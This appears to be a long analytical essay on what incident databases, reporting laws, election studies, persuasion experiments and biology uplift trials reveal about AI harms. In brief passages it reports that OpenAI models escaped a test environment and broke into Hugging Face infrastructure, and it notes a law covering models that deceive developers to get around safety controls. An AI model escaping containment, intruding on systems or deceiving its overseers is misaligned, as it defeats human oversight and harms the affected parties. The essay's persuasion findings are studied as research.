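Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The AIID added 148 entries for May to July 2026, 36% more than the 109 Atherton reported for the previous three months. But some of the increase came from the search through Kosovo's media, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. Both databases are also skewed towards incidents that English-language journalists cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that this over-represents large companies in English-speaking countries.

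### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but existing laws cover few harms. Merken and Scarcella found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) that no federal law in the United States generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Public companies must tell investors about serious cybersecurity incidents, and every state has a law on data breaches. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell the public.

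California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to the National Law Review. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination (CalMatters, 2025).

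New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The state's public records law will not apply to the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The European Union requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to publish these reports either, and that the definition of "serious" excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

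In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

If California's emergency office eventually says it has received no reports of critical incidents, that will be better evidence that none occurred than a lack of news stories would be, because the law requires developers to report such incidents. But it will not be evidence about harms outside the law's definition, such as biased hiring.

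### Reasons the record may exaggerate harm

Some biases make AI look more dangerous than it is. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that news-based databases favour incidents that are novel, are emotional or have a human story. If a chatbot features in a murder case, journalists will probably mention it, even if the killer would have done the same without it.

Public interest in AI can also increase reports of harm when the amount of harm has not changed. Reports fall as AI becomes routine and journalists stop covering ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects and suggests that underreporting is the much larger effect.

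Surprising dangers are also easier to publish than reassuring results. Three of the twelve AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 were safety tests in which researchers had gotten a chatbot to give bad answers. The database would not have listed a test in which every answer was good.

Security companies have a financial reason to publish alarming findings, because frightened customers buy protection. False alarms can also do damage. The AIID lists an allegation that an AI-assisted threat report by Koi Security led to the blocking of web domains belonging to the company MeetingTV. AI companies may benefit from alarm too. Hiscott mentions the cynical view that their leaders overstate the risks so that regulators will rely on them for guidance.

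### Disasters that leave no witnesses

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to report it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore understates the risk of such disasters. The paper is mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption in some long period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one, then eruptions happen on 500 planets and people survive on 50 of them. People also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50, or 9%, have had an eruption, so the survivors' history understates the real risk by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, this factor is (1 − P + PQ) / Q, which grows without limit as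 Q approaches zero.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out what survivors can learn from having survived. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where the chance of a fatal eruption is 1% per century, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 50%. After ten centuries, people survive on about 904 of the safe planets and one of the dangerous ones. Someone whose planet has lasted that long should be confident that it is safe.

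Survivors tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true risk would suggest, but their long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so people who find eruptions in 9% of a long series of past periods should estimate the risk at about 9%.

Thomas argues that Earth's long survival is evidence of safety, despite the objection that survivors could not have observed anything else. A Martian watching from a safe distance would have lived to see Earth's destruction, so for the Martian, Earth's survival is clearly evidence of safety. Thomas reasons that people on Earth, who know the same facts, should draw the same conclusion. The argument is persuasive but depends on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers still dispute, as Thomas acknowledges. *Anthropically blind*, a post on the online forum LessWrong,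 also rejects the anthropic shadow, the idea that survivors underestimate catastrophic risks because they could only have observed their own survival.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes no difference for most of the harms in the AI debate, because fraud, election interference and even a pandemic that killed millions would leave plenty of witnesses. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving a disaster, the factor of 5.5 in the volcano example falls to 1.0005. The dispute matters little even for the risk of human extinction from AI, because frontier models have existed for only a few years, and so short a period without a disaster is weak evidence with or without an anthropic shadow.

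## What do recent elections show about AI interference?

Recent elections are a fair test of the argument from no measured harm, because many researchers and journalists looked for AI interference in them. Experts warned that the 2024 US presidential contest would be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). They feared many deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. The World Economic Forum said in January 2024 that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) reports that more than half of Americans were very or extremely concerned about misleading AI content six weeks before the vote.

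By December the mood had changed. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, concluded that AI had not defined the campaign.

### What researchers counted in 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is one of the most detailed counts. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it covers all 78 cases on WIRED's list of known AI uses in that year's elections around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor judged whether the maker of each one meant to deceive anybody. For the deceptive ones, they also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

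Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 uses of AI they examined. They first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, then corrected this to half. The 39 include a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists who used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. They also include chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, so a use with no deceptive intent can still be harmful.

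Two researchers judged that anyone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One video on WIRED's list used a hired actor and no AI. The cost estimates are the researchers' own and apply to single items. Paying a few hundred dollars for each of 10,000 fakes aimed at different voters would be expensive, so the estimates are weak evidence about mass production.

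"Cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by mislabelling old footage, were far more common than AI fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found seven times as many of them in its collection of false claims about the US election. This ratio is more informative than a low count of AI fakes alone, because the same people collected both kinds. But the true ratio may be smaller, because fact-checkers can often expose an edited clip by finding the original, which a good AI fake doesn't have.

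The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted only AI fakes that had gone viral. Its researchers found 16 around the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 around the French and European Parliament elections. They found no sign that these had changed a result, but they worried about voters' confusion over what was real and about abuse of candidates.

The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won the primary. The Federal Communications Commission soon banned AI voices in robocalls, and it later fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that many people believed the call was from the president, though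 nobody measured how many did.

### Why some researchers expected little effect

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted something like this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (October 2023). They reasoned that the internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, and that AI can add to it without giving people more time to read it. A new fake has to compete for limited attention with news, entertainment and older fakes.

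They also argued that demand drives misinformation more than supply does. Most people see little misinformation. Those who see a lot tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they look for stories that fit what they already think. They could find plenty of these stories before AI. Making fakes more convincing also changes little, since a crude fake will satisfy someone who wants to believe it.

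Mass persuasion is hard. People discount messages from sources they don't trust, and professional campaigns spend heavily to change few votes. AI could in theory tailor a message to each voter, but the sender would still need data about the voters and a way to reach them. Simon and Altay defended the same view after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar prediction when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. They argued that the main obstacle for propagandists is distribution, and that AI makes false content easier to produce but not easier to spread.

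These researchers made their prediction in advance, when many experts were predicting the opposite, so they could not have fitted their theory to the result. Their argument is stronger than most arguments from the absence of measured harm because it also rests on a mechanism and a successful prediction. The reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" does not address either of these.

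The prediction would also have come true if few people had tried to use AI to influence the elections. According to PolitiFact, a study from November 2025 found that campaigns had been wary of using generative AI in 2024. If so, that year's elections show little about what would happen if campaigns used it more freely.

### The archive that found 71 examples

Before the 2024 election, Brennen and colleagues at New York University warned that there was very little evidence for the alarm about AI interference. Afterwards, they thought the worst predictions had clearly failed, but that with so little evidence it was just as rash to call 2024 the "AI election that wasn't", or to say, as Kapoor and Narayanan did in their subtitle, that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

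One team spent months trying to build a full archive of AI in American political communication. The team worked with the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make the material, but the consultants sent in very little. They may have been reluctant to admit using AI because voters mostly dislike it in campaigns.

Researchers tried to download the political ads in Meta's and Google's public libraries and search for the label "digitally created", but the downloaded data did not include it, so research assistants checked the ads by hand. Platforms had also cut researchers' access to data on what users see. The archive ended up with 71 examples, and Brennen and colleagues concluded that there was too little data for a firm verdict either way.

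Other lists were longer but still short. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, listed 133 deepfakes from elections worldwide. A team at Purdue University included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, but still found fewer than 500 items.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that WIRED's list may be missing many entries, but reply that other lists have similar totals. The lists aren't independent, so their agreement is not good support for WIRED's count. The people compiling them read much of the same news coverage and had the same trouble getting data from platforms, so they probably missed many of the same things.

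The gaps matter more for some kinds of interference than for others. Journalists would almost certainly have found a fake that tens of millions of Americans saw and believed, even without data access, so the short lists are good evidence that no such fake existed. A fake in a county race could go undetected because there may be no reporter to notice it, so the lists are poor evidence about those races. The NYU team did find AI in local campaigns, including ads by county and state candidates and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model.

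### What a count of deepfakes leaves out

Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, was running for re-election in 2022 when a pornographic video spread on WhatsApp with the false claim that it showed her. She believed it was a deepfake, though its origin is unclear. She won by 14 votes. Researchers cannot search private messages, and Hunter's case is known mainly because she chose to talk about it. They also cannot count the women who decide not to stand because they fear the same treatment.

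AI-generated text is also easy to miss. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The outlets already had readers, so the operatives didn't need to build an audience. It is unknown how many people read the stories or cared about them. Without OpenAI's access to the operatives' accounts, the stories might still look like ordinary journalism.

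Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. The chatbots were right about 92 to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. The paper also cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is about 21 million people. If each had asked one such question, between 1 and 1.7 million would have got a wrong answer. Nobody knows how many of those errors would have kept someone from casting a valid vote, or how often the same people would have got a wrong answer from a search engine.

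A list of fakes also leaves out genuine photos and recordings that someone has dismissed as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit politicians get from such denials the "liar's dividend", and Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as a real danger that their essay does not cover. Chatbots are little help to voters who want to check whether media is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves.

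### Slovakia and Romania

Two elections come up whenever someone argues that AI has already changed a result.

Two days before Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. Slovakia restricts campaigning and media coverage just before a vote, which made the clip harder to rebut. Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but it lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by five percentage points.

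The gap between the exit polls and the result is not evidence that the clip changed the outcome. Pollsters interviewed people who had already voted, after the clip was out, so any votes it changed should have shown up in the exit polls too. Smer had also led most polls that year. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik stressed older causes, such as distrust of institutions and politicians who spread false claims themselves. The clip may have changed some votes, but about 74,000 people would have had to switch from one party to the other because of it to reverse the result, and there is no evidence of anything close to that.

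Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with 23%. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Its reasons included undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". Declassified intelligence files described payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. Romanian journalists later reported that a rival party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

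None of this required a deepfake. The files mostly describe coordinated accounts and hidden payments, and the AI that mattered most may have been TikTok's recommendation system, which selects what users see. Sceptics can fairly say that Romania is not an example of harm from generative AI. The case is still awkward for their argument that distribution is the hard part, because somebody seems to have bought it cheaply. Language models can now write for thousands of such accounts at very little cost.

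### The US midterms of 2026

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a faked news broadcast showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She still won with 63% of the vote, though it is hard to imagine a more damaging false claim about a candidate. However, her lead was so large that the case shows little about close races.

In the United States, campaigns stopped holding back from using AI in their ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts political ads made or enhanced with AI, which researchers found by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for AI images in the ads they already monitored. The known total rose from 33 ads in May, backed by about $20 million, to 164 by early September, backed by nearly $80 million. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare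 is coming true* (2026) reports that the project's count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October. The researchers call their September count an undercount because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI use and 69% of the ads had no disclaimer.

Campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, which implies only about $60,000 for 2024. The 2024 figure is probably far too low, given how hard the NYU team found it to identify AI ads that year. Even if the true amount was 100 times higher, spending still rose about thirtyfold.

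Much of this money paid for ads that few people would call interference. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator. Other ads were closer to what people had feared. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and reciting an invented verse, according to Solender. In a Pennsylvania ad, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro said the ad was made with AI and then confessed to favouring data centres in return for donations.

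It is hard to sort such ads into deceptive and harmless. In March a Republican committee released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading out posts from X. PolitiFact explained that he had written the posts but had never read them aloud on camera. A viewer would learn what he had written but wrongly believe that the footage was real.

Ads are also the easiest part of a campaign to see. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events, and one said AI agents would eventually persuade voters through phone calls, which no public archive records.

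### Did the midterm ads work?

A week before the vote, the newsletter that published Newton (2026) had already run the headline "The AI election that wasn't" in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. The NYU team had objected to that phrase when observers used it about 2024. Afterwards, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) gave a similar verdict, but added that the real harm may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. That claim needs measurements as much as the sceptics' claims do. Americans' trust in politics and the media was low long before deepfakes, so separating AI's contribution would take surveys that follow the same people for years.

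The Democrats' midterm win does not show that AI ads failed, even though Republican groups paid for about 80 to 90% of them. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done with ordinary ads. Professionals' opinions do little to settle the question. In March, strategists told Reuters that AI ads appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, 2026), but in a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 15% of campaign consultants found AI valuable for creative work.

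An effect can be large enough to decide a close race and still be too small to measure. Suppose an AI ad takes half a percentage point off a candidate's share of the vote. Researchers polling people who saw the ad and similar people who did not would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Election polls usually include one or two thousand. Campaigns also run more ads where races are close, so the two groups would rarely be similar. Election results can rule out an AI effect of ten points, but they are hardly any help in determining whether there was an effect of half a point.

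Sceptics reasonably reply that a gaffe, the weather or an ordinary attack ad could also produce a half-point shift, and that the marginal risk from AI is zero if a campaign could have got the same half-point from an actor and a video editor. Finding out whether AI persuades better than those alternatives requires controlled experiments.

One part of the 2024 verdict, that political campaigns make little use of AI, was true then but is plainly false now, at least in the United States. The other part, that AI has not visibly decided a national election, still holds, and the evidence for it is better after 2026 because campaigns tried to sway voters with AI. But the explanation for it is weaker, because Simon, Altay and Mercier, and Kapoor and Narayanan, were thinking mostly of propagandists who struggle to find an audience. Political campaigns can buy one, and they spent a total of $187 million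 promoting AI ads in the 2026 midterms.

Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that their argument fits best where a race is close and polarised and the parties are equally able to reach voters, who have already heard all they want to. A contest for governor of a large state is like that. Voters in a primary or a county race often know almost nothing about the candidates, and researchers have the least data on these races.

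## Why do experiments find that AI persuades when election studies find little effect?

In controlled experiments on AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position or to do a neutral task, then compare the two groups' opinions. Most of the effects have been large by the usual standards of political persuasion.

### The two big studies of 2025

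*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and those with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised it by 11.8. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

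The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, which should reassure people who feared that AI would win votes by targeting each voter's weaknesses.

The researchers also fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another language model, and rated 81% accurate. Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. For example, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, though, because a model told to make things up produced more falsehoods without persuading significantly more people.

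*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested support for candidates, which is closer to what decides an election. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts were around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents.

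A person can move 3.9 points on a 100-point scale without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump by a wide margin, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters switched.

### Is AI better than a human persuader?

The marginal risk from chatbots depends partly on whether they persuade better than the tools campaigns already have. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos of people making a political case, including real campaign ads. Across two experiments with 10,417 people, the two methods were about equally persuasive.

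Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a different result with newer models. They had people in the UK discuss policy by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

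The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The amount of text may also explain why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for AI. Their chatbots' instructions drew on training for door-to-door canvassers and emphasized listening and building rapport. The chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about the length of one reply from the AI that beat the debaters.

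Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. If elections work similarly, chatbots might help campaigns more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents, though voting takes much more effort than signing a petition.

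### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning show much smaller effects than the AI experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments on ads, canvassing, calls and mail, and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Nine new experiments in the paper also averaged zero. Kalla and Broockman found persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow the party label. They also found it when campaigns contacted people long before a general election and the effect was measured immediately, but it faded before election day.

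Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month online ad campaign against Trump in 2020, aimed at about two million voters in five battleground states. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure was well within the margin of error. The researchers could not see how anyone voted, because ballots are secret.

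Other field trials have had similar results. The campaign group Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 points, while the 0.1-point effect of another was too small to interpret. Kousser and colleagues spent weeks sending videos, texts and postcards about election safeguards to conservative voters around Houston. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the messages did not make these voters trust elections more.

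Ads and canvassers also change opinions in surveys but have little effect in general elections, so the gap between experiments and elections is not unique to AI. This supports the sceptics' expectation that AI's effect will shrink in elections too, but it does not show that AI would lose its advantage over other methods.

### Why effects shrink outside the survey

Researchers pay their participants, and a person who has agreed to spend nine minutes discussing politics will usually do so. Voters have made no such agreement and may be busy with other things. Simon and Altay made this point when they argued that attention, not the supply of messages, limits propaganda.

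Chen and colleagues measured how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. In their first experiment, a conversation had raised support for a policy by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, each vote costs about $74. Paying people to take part lowered this to between $48 and $53. They estimated $100 per vote for ordinary video ads, so chatbots looked cheaper.

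However, the comparison treats the two methods differently, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for video ads but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. If they had used 14% for the ads, a vote won with an ad would have cost about $7, a tenth of the cost with a chatbot. People who choose to type replies to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for an ad to end, so the chatbot's effect should be reduced by less than the ad's, but perhaps the difference should be smaller than the one they assumed.

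Reaching enough people is harder still. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw a Meta ad offering $1 for a conversation with the chatbot sent it at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing such an ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes.

A campaign in Wisconsin had a similar response rate in April 2026, when a group supporting Chris Taylor for the state's Supreme Court had a chatbot text undecided voters. Of the more than 1.1 million people who received a message, over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in every 20 of those conversations won Taylor a vote, the chatbot gained her about 500 votes in a race she won easily.

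Vendors give more favorable figures. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that 5 to 10% of people reply. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were texting voters this way by late October.

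The effects also fade with time. In September 2026, the team that tested AI against debaters and canvassers surveyed 2,782 of its participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that wants the full effect would have to reach voters in the last days before an election, when other campaigns are also trying to reach them.

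Opponents can also respond by running their own chatbots and telling voters not to trust the other side's. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and those who thought it was politically biased were harder to persuade. If both sides use equally good chatbots, their effects on the election result may roughly cancel out. The result would then look as if AI had persuaded nobody, even if many voters had changed their minds and picked up false claims.

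### How hard it is to detect half a point

Detecting a half-point effect from an AI ad in the midterms would have taken about 157,000 people in each group. That figure comes from an approximate formula for n, the number of people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the starting level of support (0.5) and d is the shift (0.005). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

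| Shift to detect | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

The Houston trial surveyed about 6,400 voters. If they had answered a yes-or-no question about trust, the survey could have reliably detected a shift of 3.5 percentage points but not one of half a point.

Half a point can matter a great deal in a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than 0.7 points each. If half a percent of the voters in those states had switched from Biden to Trump, each margin would have moved by a full point, and the electoral college would have tied. A typical election study can therefore support the claim that AI had no measurable effect, but not the claim that it had no effect that matters. An effect too small to measure could also be zero, so somebody who says that AI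 swung a close election needs more evidence than the narrow margin.

Low reply rates make detection harder. Suppose the Wisconsin group had texted only a random half of its 1.1 million voters. By comparing how the two halves voted, it could have detected a difference as small as about 0.27 percentage points. If only 1% of people replied and the texts affected no one else, the chatbot would have had to win over nearly 30% of those who replied to make a difference that large.

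A better design is to send the text to everyone and randomise which chatbot people talk to when they reply. Half of the 10,000 people who replied could have talked to the persuasive chatbot, and the other half to one that only gave polling places and opening hours. If the group had been able to survey them all afterwards, it could have detected a shift of about 2.8 points among people who use such chatbots. This would cost a campaign very little, although the campaign would lose some of the persuasion it was paying for. Wisconsin Public Radio's report mentions no test of this kind.

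### When voters start the conversation

Chen and colleagues had to pay for every conversation because they were asking people to do something unusual, but people now talk to chatbots without anyone recruiting them. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters asking ChatGPT whom to vote for before the midterms.

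This weakens the sceptics' argument about exposure, but only for some persuaders. A campaign or a foreign government still has to find an audience, while a company that runs a popular chatbot already has users who pay attention to its answers and often trust them. If 10% of voters consult a chatbot about an election, and the chatbot moves them 5 points towards one candidate, the result shifts by half a point, which election studies would be unlikely to detect.

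The 5 points in that example come from experiments in which the chatbot was trying to persuade. Most people asking about an election want a date or a summary of a ballot measure, and an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to argue with them. On the other hand, the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and someone asking for neutral information is less likely to be on guard. Daily use might also make up for the fading of effects, because a user can hear the same slant many times. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations but call for experiments that do.

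Researchers can look for a slant before an election by putting the same questions to a chatbot thousands of times, varying the candidate and the user's apparent politics, and comparing the answers. This would not show how many votes the slant changed, but it could expose the problem in time to fix it.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to test its models for severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, no longer tracks persuasion. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

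OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds safeguards to back up the prohibition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research topic, and that the other big AI companies' frameworks already left it out. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, suggesting to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

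Persuasion fits some of the five conditions badly because its effects are gradual and fade. But an election result is hard to reverse, and the condition that a risk be measurable is hard to apply. Experiments can measure quite precisely how well a chatbot persuades, but nobody has a good way to measure its effect on an election. A company that considered only the effect on elections could drop the risk because the harm is hard to detect.

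OpenAI's old persuasion tests were not a great loss. Chen and colleagues point out that for its o1 model, OpenAI mainly asked people to rate how persuasive the messages seemed, and such ratings rarely match how much messages change minds. A better test would have asked people for their opinions before and after, as the 2025 studies did.

A ban on political manipulation also covers only OpenAI's own products. In experiments released in July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped the category, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employed several of the researchers and also funded the later contest between AI and expert persuaders.

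## What do trials of AI help with biology rule out?

Researchers can measure uplift in biology fairly directly. They give one group an AI model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. No ethical trial can involve a real attack, so participants either do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills or write plans for experts to grade.

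### Two null results from 2024

In one of the first of these trials, RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan fictional biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND gave some teams a language model as well as the internet and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The p-value was 0.64, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

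A trial with fifteen teams can reliably detect only a very large effect. Even if the teams had been split equally between the two groups, the trial would have had an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if the typical team with AI did better than about 94% of the teams without it. The trial also used models from the summer of 2023, so its result doesn't show how much current models help.

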